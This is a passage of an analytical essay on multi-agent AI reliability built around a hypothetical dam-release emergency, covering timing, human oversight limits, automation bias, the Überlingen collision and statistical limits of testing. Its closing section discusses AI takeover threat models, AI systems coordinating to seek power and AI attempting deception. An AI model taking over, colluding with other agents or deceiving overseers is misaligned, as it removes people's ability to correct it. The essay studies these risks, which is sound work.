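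The DASH 3 result looks much better for AI. The official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, presents it as an improvement in both speed and quality, but the comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund added that the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The best tool's developers had also cleaned up all the data and translated the written briefings for it. Producing a plan was one of 13 steps towards carrying it out, and none of the tools was ready for use. The 97% figure is therefore evidence that a well-prepared tool can plan quickly and well, but not that a newly connected one can.

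A later trial, the MASH experiment of May 2026, came closer to an assembled system by bringing together AI services from earlier DASH trials (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). Ohlund reported a "significant acceleration in decision-making speed" before analysis of the data was finished (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). In the latest DASH trial, competing companies' tools ran together under a government-owned orchestrator (ExecutiveGov, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). This arrangement could show how validity changes when tools have to use one another's output, and the river authority would learn more from that than from another measurement of speed.

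### The slowest branch

If several agents work in parallel, the plan is ready only when the last of them finishes. Suppose three agents plan evacuation routes for separate districts, and each is on time 95% of the time. If their delays are independent, all three are on time

0.95³ = 85.7%

of the time. For the whole set to be on time 95% of the time, each agent would have to manage 98.3%. As with errors in a chain, a common cause such as a slow server would raise this figure, to 95% at most, provided that it doesn't also make each agent late more often.

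Waiting also makes information older. If a new forecast comes every 30 minutes and the routing agent needs 20 minutes, the forecast it used is 20 to 50 minutes old by the time the routes are ready. If drafting the orders takes another 15 minutes, the forecast is then 35 to 65 minutes old. Even if each agent used the newest forecast available when it started, the orders can still send people along a road that has since flooded.

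More frequent updates would solve only part of the problem, because an agent that restarts whenever a number changes may never finish. The authority could instead decide beforehand which changes matter. Just before sending the orders, a program would compare the latest gauge reading with the one used in the plan, and return the plan for revision only if the difference exceeded a set limit. Goel and colleagues' cooking agent follows a similar rule.

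A short deadline also leaves less time to agree on conventions. Ten minutes spent agreeing on units, map coordinates and who decides what is 3% of a six-hour deadline but a third of a half-hour one, so agents in a hurry are more likely to skip it. Long reasoning has a similar effect. In the negotiation study, GPT-5 reasoned so much before each message that its negotiations averaged about two and a half messages, hardly enough to notice and correct a misunderstanding. None of the four real-time studies varied the deadline and the partner together, so the size of this effect is unknown.

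### Tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small faults spread quickly through tightly coupled systems, where steps must follow one another in a fixed order and without much delay, with little spare time or resources. In a loosely coupled system, such as a university, people can wait, change the order or find a substitute. A lecturer who falls ill, for example, can teach the class next week.

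If each of the five stages of the dam plan takes an hour, the authority has an hour of slack. A forecast that is 20 minutes late then delays the later stages but not the release. With only five hours available, the same delay either makes the release late or forces another agent to hurry, which may cause an error.

Checking also helps less when there is little slack in the schedule. The earlier figure of 97.0% for the five-stage chain with a checker depends on having time to repair every error the checker catches. If there is time to repair only half of them, the figure drops to 91.3%.

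Perrow considered dams tightly coupled but fairly simple, because their parts mostly affect one another in expected ways. He thought accidents were inevitable in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex, such as nuclear power stations. Using a group of agents that share data, messages and servers could move a dam release towards that category. Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have very few serious accidents. Their examples are less reassuring for a newly assembled system, because those organisations depend on people constantly practising together.

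### Slack, fallback plans and fewer handovers

The authority can keep some time in reserve, prepare a fallback plan, or reduce the number of handovers. The table compares these remedies using invented values, with a full plan worth 100, the fallback worth 60, and no plan by the deadline worth 0. To keep time in reserve, the agents finish planning sooner, which lowers the value of the plan to 95.

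| Arrangement | Everything on time | Expected value without a fallback | Expected value with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three branches, each on time 95% of the time | 85.7% | 85.7 | 94.3 |
| The same branches with slack, each on time 99% of the time | 97.0% | 92.2 | 94.0 |
| Two branches, each on time 95% of the time | 90.3% | 90.3 | 96.1 |

Slack gives the largest improvement of the three arrangements when there is no fallback. If there is one, adding slack slightly lowers the expected value, because the plan is a little worse and being late matters less. The result would change if the fallback were poor or if a late plan caused other damage. Slack also leaves time to repair errors, a benefit not included in the table.

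Merging two branches removes a handover and one source of delay, but the agent that does both jobs may take longer. In the table, merging is better only if that agent is on time more than about 90% of the time.

A fallback plan needs its own deadline. If the crew needs 40 minutes to start a standard release by hand and the gates must be open by the end of the sixth hour, the authority has to switch to the fallback within five hours and 20 minutes. If it waits ten minutes longer for a better plan, it could end up without one and with too little time to carry out the fallback.

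The default when nobody decides also matters. In Snake the default is to keep going straight, which can mean hitting a wall, and at the dam it may be to keep the gates closed while the water rises. Before the season starts, the authority could prepare a standard release for each of several reservoir levels, then replace it during the emergency with any agent's draft that has passed the checks. Barazandeh and colleagues tested a similar rule. They requested a fast answer and a thinking answer at the same time and used the thinking one if it arrived in time. In a replay of recorded answers, this did slightly better than the better of the two modes alone, at 1.78 times the cost of thinking, but a live test was inconclusive. For a single attempt, paying for both answers is probably worthwhile, as long as the extra requests don't slow the server down.

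## Human overseers as parts of the system

The duty officer handles questions the agents cannot settle and makes the last check before the gates open. She is a component of the system, and how much she adds to its reliability depends on her detection rate (the share of errors she recognises), her response time and the number of decisions she can handle.

### What one person can check

Suppose the agents send her 120 requests for approval in six hours. If the requests arrive evenly and she does nothing else, she has three minutes for each. More will probably arrive near the end, because most evacuation orders aren't ready until then. If 40 arrive in the last hour, she has 90 seconds for each.

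Her chance of stopping a given error is

a × d × r,

where a is the share of requests she really examines, d is her detection rate for those requests, and r is the chance that she responds before the action becomes final. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can examine only 72 of the 120 requests, so a is 60%. With d at 80% and r at 90%, she stops about 43% of errors. This lower figure, not the 80%, belongs in the earlier formula for a chain with a checker.

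Requests also have to wait for one another. If they arrive at random, on average every T minutes, and a check takes s minutes on average, a standard queueing formula puts the average time from request to answer at

s / (1 − s/T).

With T at three minutes, a two-minute check gives an average of six minutes and a two-and-a-half-minute check gives 15. These are long-run averages, and six hours may be too short for the longer queue to build up fully. Still, when the officer is already busy, a slightly longer check can cause a large delay. Reid and colleagues list oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures of multi-agent systems.

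The authority can ration her attention. If only ten of the 120 actions are irreversible, she can spend 15 minutes on each of those and still have almost two minutes for each of the others. Or the harness could let the reversible actions through, and she could inspect a sample of them.

### Approving, monitoring and taking over

People often call all of the following roles "human in the loop", but they need different conditions.

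| Role | When it can work | In the dam case |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action before it happens | Requests are few, and the overseer has evidence that doesn't come from the agent | The officer reads a gauge herself before she signs the release |
| Monitoring, with the power to intervene | Errors show up early on something she is watching, and there is time to reverse them | She watches the river as the gates open in small steps |
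| Taking over after a failure | She knows the current situation, has practised the job, and has time left to do it | The planning software crashes in the fourth hour, and she starts the standard release by hand |

One person may have to fill several roles at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that someone who uses an agent for their own goal must also grant permissions, assess the agent's accuracy, judge whether its steps are safe and foresee their consequences. The paper also argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see what is happening in it. An officer who knows the river only through the forecasting agent's summary doesn't meet that condition.

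### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task in which students had to respond to events shown on gauges. Some students also had a computer that announced events and recommended actions, usually correctly. When the computer missed an event, these students responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the computer. Students with the computer also followed about 65% of its wrong recommendations, although the gauges showed that these were wrong.

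Experts also follow wrong automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time. A duty officer with decades on the river would therefore probably resist a wrong forecast more often than a new officer would, but would still often accept it.

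Overseers of current agents may check a lot and still miss errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially. An overseer's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for a known detection rate.

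For the few irreversible decisions, the officer could write down her own rough estimate before she sees the agent's. If she expects 300 cubic metres per second and the agent forecasts 3,000, she has a specific discrepancy to ask about.

### Watching a system that usually works

A person who only monitors has little to do most of the time, which makes it hard to stay alert. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). People steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while software monitored other gauges for faults, and they had to step in when the software missed one. They noticed about 33% of the misses when the software's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to monitor the gauges detected the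 misses very well.

If the officer is to monitor, she should therefore have no other duties, such as answering the telephone. The result also suggests that consistent agents may make an overseer less watchful, even though their consistency makes a rehearsal more informative, as the Princeton work on reliability implies.

Monitoring can also weaken a person's understanding. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), had people make navigation decisions with an expert system that later failed. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the failure. They had perceived the raw information about as well as the others but understood its significance less well. Similarly, the officer might know every gate setting but not why the agents had chosen it.

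### Sudden takeover

Natasha Merat and colleagues studied takeovers in a driving simulator in *Transition to Manual* (2014). The automation handed control back either at regular intervals or when the driver had looked away from the road for some time. In both conditions, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position on the road. But after the first 10 seconds or so, their steering was steadier with the regular handovers. This suggests that people take over better when they can expect the handover, though drivers in the second condition were also distracted, since looking away was what triggered it.

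Driving is a familiar skill, and drivers can see most of what they need through the windscreen. The duty officer would have to find out which gates have moved, which orders have gone out and which roads are still open. If this takes her 15 minutes, the authority has to add that time to the 40 minutes the crew needs for a manual release. The latest time for switching to the fallback then moves from five hours and 20 minutes to five hours and five minutes.

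Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation also takes away the routine work that keeps up people's skills, then leaves them the cases it cannot handle. An officer who has let agents plan every small release for two years may be out of practice when she has to plan a large one.

### When people and AI do better together

Adding a person to an AI system doesn't automatically make it more accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23), where g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

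The outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI did, adding a person lowered the result by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
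| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as the duty officer would. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy on tasks that required choosing between fixed options. They seemed to gain on tasks that required people to create something, but that gain, taken by itself, could have been due to chance.

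Most of these experiments predate today's language models. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The pattern therefore seems to hold for generative AI too. However, the agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

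The two analyses differ on what helps. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations from the AI nor dividing the work made a significant difference, but only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance. In *AutoAnalysis*, dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons, and explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people alone. These associations don't establish causes, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

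Part of the loss may also be statistical. Each experiment measures the person and the AI with some error, and the higher of two uncertain scores is more likely to be an overestimate. More importantly for the dam, both analyses concern average performance. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worthwhile if she prevents a rare disaster, but an experiment with few disasters can't show whether she would.

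The results give the river authority a reason to divide the officer's work according to what she knows. If the forecasting agent predicts flows better than she does, she shouldn't adjust its figures by instinct. She may be much better at judging whether the campsite is empty, since she can telephone the warden.

### One person and several agents

Research on robots offers a rough way to estimate how many agents one person can supervise. Jacob Crandall and colleagues (2005) used the formula

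number of robots = N/I + 1,

where N is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention and I is how long each intervention takes. If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of the officer's time, she can supervise five. If it needs her after every five minutes of work, she can supervise two.

The formula assumes that the agents take turns, and it leaves out the time she needs to recall what each one was doing. If the rainfall doubled, the forecasting, scheduling and routing agents would all need her attention at once, so her capacity would be lowest when it mattered most.

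There is still little evidence from current agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 software developers, 12 of them at one company. The developers gave agents fairly small tasks, so watching an agent work was optional and reviewing the result was easier. A dam plan has larger parts that depend on one another, so leaving all review until the end would be riskier.

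*ParallelPilot* (2026) examines people who direct several coding agents at the same time. Its measures include the largest number of agents running at once and the number people felt comfortable supervising. Neither measures how many of the agents' errors people catch, and a person could feel comfortable with five agents while missing most of their errors. Confidence stayed flat in *Looks Fine to Me*, which is a reason to distinguish comfort from error detection.

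Better displays could raise overseers' capacity. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of showing people an agent's finished work, including the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Such a display might let the officer see that the agent assumed the eastern bridge was open, without reading an hour of logs. But the study simulated the software that would find such assumptions, and real software could miss the one that matters.

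### The collision at Überlingen

An alert overseer can still make matters worse if her instructions conflict with those of another safeguard. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided above Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes. This account draws on *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, and *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

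Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, in airspace that Germany had delegated to controllers in Zurich. One controller was on duty while his colleague rested, a practice the company had tolerated for years. He was working at two screens about three metres apart because an unexpected Airbus was approaching a nearby airport. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system, and the backup didn't work. Their maintenance had also disabled a visual alarm that would have warned him two and a half minutes before the collision, but nobody had told him. He also didn't know that two specialists in the room could have helped him.

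Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system. The computers on two converging aircraft exchange signals so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend. The design assumes that both crews will obey within five seconds.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
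| 43 | | | Orders the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS commands a climb as the crew begins to descend | TCAS commands a descent, and the crew obeys | |
| 29 | The crew keeps descending | | Repeats the order |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent | |
| 13 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent by radio | Is dealing with the Airbus and misses the report |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb | | |

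In the Tupolev's cockpit, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor in charge answered, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot, who had no official duties on the flight, mentioned the command again but didn't insist. Even the instructor's position was unclear on paper, since the airline's documents named another pilot as commander.

Both crews followed the procedures they had learned. The Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing crew had learned to obey TCAS even if a controller told them otherwise. International rules did not clearly settle which to follow, and one document left the choice to the pilots' best judgement. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which could mean that the controller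 came first.

Either safeguard might have worked without the other. According to the BFU, the controller's late order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The FAA concludes that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The controller could not see the TCAS commands, so he believed he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.

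A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his screen and telephoned Zurich three times without an answer. The FAA attributes the unanswered calls to the telephone failure. The BFU found that the main telephone system had started working again seven seconds before the first call, and thinks the Zurich controller probably ignored the ringing because nobody had told him the system was back in service. The Karlsruhe controller could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required him to coordinate with Zurich first.

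A similar case had occurred in Japan 17 months earlier. A Boeing 747 followed a controller's mistaken order to descend, against its TCAS command, while a DC-10 descended as its own TCAS commanded. The crews saw each other and avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Japan's recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization arrived a few weeks after Überlingen. From November 2003, strengthened international procedures stressed that crews must follow TCAS and never manoeuvre against it.

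### Rules of authority

Each crew at Überlingen had a clear rule, but the crews, like Alice and Bob with their light, had no shared convention. For the dam, the authority has to decide who can stop the system, whose instruction prevails, and what happens if nobody responds. Every component that might receive conflicting instructions needs the same answers.

Any person or agent could have the right to pause an action that is still reversible, while only the duty officer could resume it. The authority also has to define what "stop" means for each action. Stopping an evacuation message means not sending it, but stopping all work while the reservoir rises may be the most dangerous choice, so in that case the stop command should start the fallback release. The officer also needs a way to stop components that belong to someone else, because under federated governance the authority cannot control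 the road agency's agent on its own.

Aviation had good reasons to give TCAS priority. It acts when little time is left, has current data from both aircraft, and coordinates their manoeuvres. A similar rule for the dam might let an automatic limit on the gates override the scheduling agent and the duty officer, since either might overlook a second gate that is already open. But the limit could depend on a faulty gauge, so the authority could allow two named people to override it together after checking the river directly. Whoever overrides an instruction must make sure everyone still acting on it knows, which the Boeing crew tried and failed to do by radio.

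If the officer doesn't answer within five minutes, the request could go to a deputy, and if the deputy doesn't answer either, the system could carry out a default action chosen beforehand. For an evacuation message, the default might be to send it, since a needless evacuation does less harm than a missed one. For an unusual release, the default should probably be the standard release. A component that cannot reach its overseer also needs permission to use another channel. Karlsruhe's controller didn't have that permission.

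These rules should be short enough for a person to remember under stress. They also need testing against combinations of events, because a rule such as "the officer decides" doesn't help if the officer's decision conflicts with the gate limit while the telephone is out of service.

### High-reliability organisations

Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that any high-risk use of AI needs people and AI to work together as a high-reliability organisation, such as the aircraft carriers that La Porte and his colleagues studied. He reasons that powerful technology magnifies human mistakes as well as design errors. He cites the USS *Vincennes*, a US Navy cruiser with an automated defence system, which shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. The Navy later adopted high-reliability practices on ships of this type.

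Dietterich takes five practices from work by Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld (1999). The last column covers how far a newly assembled team could follow each practice.

| Practice | What the organisation does | What a team formed today could do |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Studies near misses and treats a lack of reported problems as a warning | Read reports of earlier floods, since it has no near misses of its own |
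| Reluctance to simplify | Brings different kinds of expertise to every unexpected event | Use different models and call an outside hydrologist |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keeps a small group that always understands the overall situation | Give one person this job and no other |
| Commitment to resilience | Practises improvising and forming new teams quickly | Rely on what its members practised elsewhere |
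| Flexible structure | Lets anyone raise an alarm or halt operations, and experts decide | Grant the right, though newcomers may hesitate to use it |

The objection is that organisations build these habits over years, through training and mutual trust, while the dam team has six hours. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) supports this objection, listing continuous training, often by simulation, and a strong culture of vigilance among the typical traits of such organisations. The Tupolev's copilot shows the difficulty with the last practice in the table, because he spoke up but an instructor who was new to the crew had already decided.

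Dietterich's account contains a partial answer, because these organisations also practise forming teams at short notice. Their members may be strangers to one another but still share procedures, vocabulary and an expectation that anyone may object. A river authority could give its staff this background through regular flood exercises, even if it replaces the agents every few months. The agents would still be unfamiliar, but the staff would already know their own roles. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) treats human operators as the part of a complex system that can add flexibility without reducing reliability, though an officer with 120 approvals in her queue has little room to be flexible.

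Flexible structures also seem to be in tension with the fixed priorities needed to prevent accidents like Überlingen. The 2021 guide describes high-reliability organisations as centralised in policy and culture but decentralised in their decisions. Similarly, the authority could fix the few rules that settle conflicts and leave other decisions to whoever knows most about them.

In AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), Dietterich adds that an AI system should be able to halt operations, as any human team member can, and should watch the team for overconfidence, inattention and similar problems. This could help an officer who hasn't noticed that she is approving everything. But the system could also contradict her and would sometimes raise false alarms, so the rules of authority would have to cover it.

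Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability. His example is face recognition in South Wales, where 15 police deployments caught 234 wanted people and produced 2,451 false alarms. A team with time to check each alarm might handle that many, but an officer facing an armed suspect could not. Applied strictly, his condition would rule out most teams assembled within hours. In an emergency, though, going without AI also carries risk, and the authority has to compare the two risks. If it has one tired officer and no deputy, it could let the agents draft evacuation routes for her to check and leave the gates to a crew that has done the standard release before.

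## What test results can show about a single attempt

The river authority needs to know how likely the assembled system is to plan this release correctly, so that it can compare the risk of using the agents with the risk of going without them. Tests are the obvious source of evidence, but they cover many runs, and the release will happen only once.

### A probability for something that happens once

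People can read a 95% chance of success as a frequency or as a degree of belief. As a frequency, it means the system would succeed in about 95 of every 100 similar runs. As a degree of belief, it means how strongly someone should expect success given the evidence, which makes sense even for a single release. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer degrees of belief, which an observer revises as test results come in.

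The authority still needs frequencies, because its evidence comes from other runs. It has to decide which of those runs are similar enough to count, which is called the reference-class problem. Suppose it has these records.

| Runs it could count | Successes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that staff planned at this dam | 24 of 24 | No agents took part |
| The forecasting agent's work on other rivers | 1,940 of 2,000 | Covers one stage out of five |
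| Rehearsals of the whole system on simulated floods | 60 of 60 | No real water or frightened residents |
| Rehearsals in which the rainfall doubled halfway | 3 of 3 | Too few to mean much |

Littlewood and Strigini identify two sources of error in such forecasts. The record is only a sample, and the new case may differ from everything in it. A broader class gives a larger sample but usually makes the second error worse. They also point out that software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity, so nobody can say, for example, how much experience of building automatic landing systems should count towards building an aircraft's flight controls. The authority has the same problem if its rehearsals covered heavy rain and the real flood comes from melting snow.

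### Sixty clean rehearsals

Suppose the authority counts the 60 rehearsals of the whole system, all of them successful. If the system fails with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs, it gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

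When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/n.

For 60 rehearsals, the exact limit is 4.9%. A limit of one in a thousand needs about 3,000 clean rehearsals. At six hours each, these would take two years without a break. The authority could run copies of the agents side by side, but it has only one duty officer.

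The failure rate could be 4% or almost zero, so the limit is not an estimate of it. An observer who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then saw n successes and no failures, would give the next run a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. After 60 successes this is 98.4%. The same observer would give only about even odds that the next 60 runs will all succeed.

A single failure among the 60 would raise the upper limit to 7.7%. The engineers would presumably repair the fault, but the repair could introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the system for a long time afterwards, so the authority could not continue counting from 60.

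### What the limit assumes

The limit of 4.9% depends on assumptions that an assembled system easily violates. For each assumption, the last column gives the limit after one plausible violation.

| Assumption | A breach in the dam case | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| The runs are independent | The rehearsals repeat 12 simulated floods five times each, and the result depends entirely on the flood | 22.1% |
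| The system stays the same | A supplier replaces its model after the 40th rehearsal | 13.9% |
| The conditions match the real ones | There is a 10% chance that the real flood differs in a way that makes the system fail | 14.4% |
| The scoring is correct | The scoring program misses half of the bad plans | 9.7% |

Rehearsals can also stop being independent if agents keep notes from one to the next. The system can change even when the model stays the same. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, including its prompts, tools and workflow. The duty officer also changes as an overseer over the course of 60 rehearsals.

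Matching test conditions to real use is even harder. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that testers must choose cases at random in the proportions that will occur in real use. Nobody knows those proportions for a flood that comes once in decades.

The 14.4% in the table uses a cautious method that Littlewood and Strigini describe, which treats the system as certain to fail if the assumption is false. The limit is then 90% of 4.9%, plus the 10% chance that the assumption is false. With 3,000 clean rehearsals instead of 60, it would fall only to 10.1%, because extra runs of the same kind don't reduce the doubt about the conditions. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, similarly note that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible in practice, so it now matters more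 whether the simulation and the scoring can be trusted.

### Why testing alone is not enough for aircraft

In 1993 two papers argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish the reliability that the most critical software needs. For civil aircraft, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

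In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long a test would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

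Both papers also considered ways to shorten the test. Engineers can repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement, but the common faults appear first and the rare ones take longer and longer to find. In one set of data from Littlewood and Strigini, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. For one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the last fault engineers would have to remove would take about 340,000 years to appear.

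A developer's good record doesn't guarantee that the next system will succeed either. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the formula above still gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next will fail. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may describe the world incorrectly.

Very reliable software may still exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can know a product is that reliable until it has been in use for a very long time.

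The dam release doesn't need to meet the aircraft standard, because aircraft make millions of flights and this system will plan one release. If the authority accepts a risk of one in a thousand, it needs thousands of test runs rather than millions of years of testing. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need about 16 days of testing. The dam system also acts rarely, but each test takes hours. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can establish. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence someone can practically collect.

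### Understanding as well as testing

Aircraft do get certified, and their safety record is good. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this to engineers examining the design closely enough to be confident that it has few or no faults, then confirming this with tests. Without that prior confidence, a thousand hours of testing without a failure give about even odds of another thousand. If engineers were already 95% confident that the system had no faults, the same test would let them expect about 10,000 more hours without a failure.

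Airlines can then add to the evidence each year, since a good first year supports a prediction about the second. The river authority will make its release only once, so it cannot build up evidence this way.

Engineers can combine test results with their prior confidence in the system. Suppose they have studied the interfaces and are 90% sure that they contain no serious mismatch. If a mismatch would cause one run in 20 to fail, then 60 rehearsals without a failure reduce the chance that one exists from 10% to about 0.5%. But if it would cause the plan to fail only when rainfall doubles, and no rehearsal included this, the chance stays at 10%. Only someone who understands the system well enough to suspect that rainfall matters could reduce it.

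For critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask for a nearly complete understanding of the components and how they interact. Poor interaction between components contributed to a death in 2018, when an Uber self-driving car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so the component that tracked moving objects never correctly predicted her path.

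Nobody can currently meet this demand for a language model. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and engineers cannot use them to explain why it will act correctly in every situation. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that this is infeasible at present, and suggest trusting the model less and surrounding it with simpler components, called guards, that check its actions and intervene.

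A guard built from ordinary software can keep a drone inside a permitted area, because conventional navigation shows where the drone is. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, which usually takes another learned model. The dam needs both kinds of guard. An ordinary program can enforce the automatic limit on the gates, but a program that looks for people in camera images of the campsite would probably use a learned model, which would raise the same problem of assurance.

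In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes describes how engineers get a new device to work the first time. They know exactly what it should do and under what conditions, and they compare detailed measurements from every test with their models' predictions. A component of the Parker Solar Probe worked in the sun's outer atmosphere although nobody could test it there first. Byrnes doubts that this approach can work for an AI that founds and runs companies, because nobody could specify what it should do each day. The flood plan is an easier case because engineers can specify a safe water level and a maximum gate speed even if they don't understand how the agents arrive at a schedule.

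### The first critical try

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, discuss a more extreme kind of single attempt. Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that people will have to align a dangerously powerful AI on the "first critical try", although he doesn't consider the problem impossible in principle. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, separates several claims about this idea that people often run together. The full argument needs four premises.

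1. At some point, developers will build an AI system that could take over the world if it tried.
2. From then on, people's safety depends on what the system chooses to do, and no longer on limits to what it can do.
3. If it chooses to take over, nobody will be able to correct the mistake and try again.
4. Developers cannot learn enough about that choice from weaker systems, or from tests in which a takeover is impossible.

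The conclusion is that developers must succeed the first time without adequate evidence that they will.

Carlsmith thinks people can avoid the first premise by keeping any one system from becoming that powerful. It is harder to prevent a group of systems from having enough power together, especially if people rely on some AI agents to restrain others. Such a group might coordinate, or its members might seek power separately at about the same time.

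Irreversibility alone is no reason for alarm. A sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because the drinker could not learn from a fatal poisoning, but poison is very unlikely. The AI case is worrying because of the fourth premise, which Carlsmith stresses is a separate claim. People landed on the moon on the first try because they had learned enough from less dangerous flights. Developers might similarly catch a weaker AI attempting a takeover and learn from it.

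Much of the dispute is about how much people could learn from such experience. Readers of Yudkowsky's later post, *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), quote Paul Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky often moves from saying "you have to get alignment right on the first try" to saying "you can't learn anything beforehand". Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the question was always whether people can learn enough. Sam Marks, whom they also quote, expects AI systems to try deception before they are good at it, giving developers some chances to improve their methods. Byrnes replies to this kind of hope that when people feared a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, testing a bomb a tenth as powerful would not have shown that the full-sized one was safe.

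Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes safeguards that would let developers notice and correct a misaligned model even after deployment. This challenges the third premise for early systems, but not for systems that can defeat the safeguards. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, which raises the reference-class problem again, with much more at stake, since it concerns how well results from one situation carry over to another.

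### Making an attempt less final

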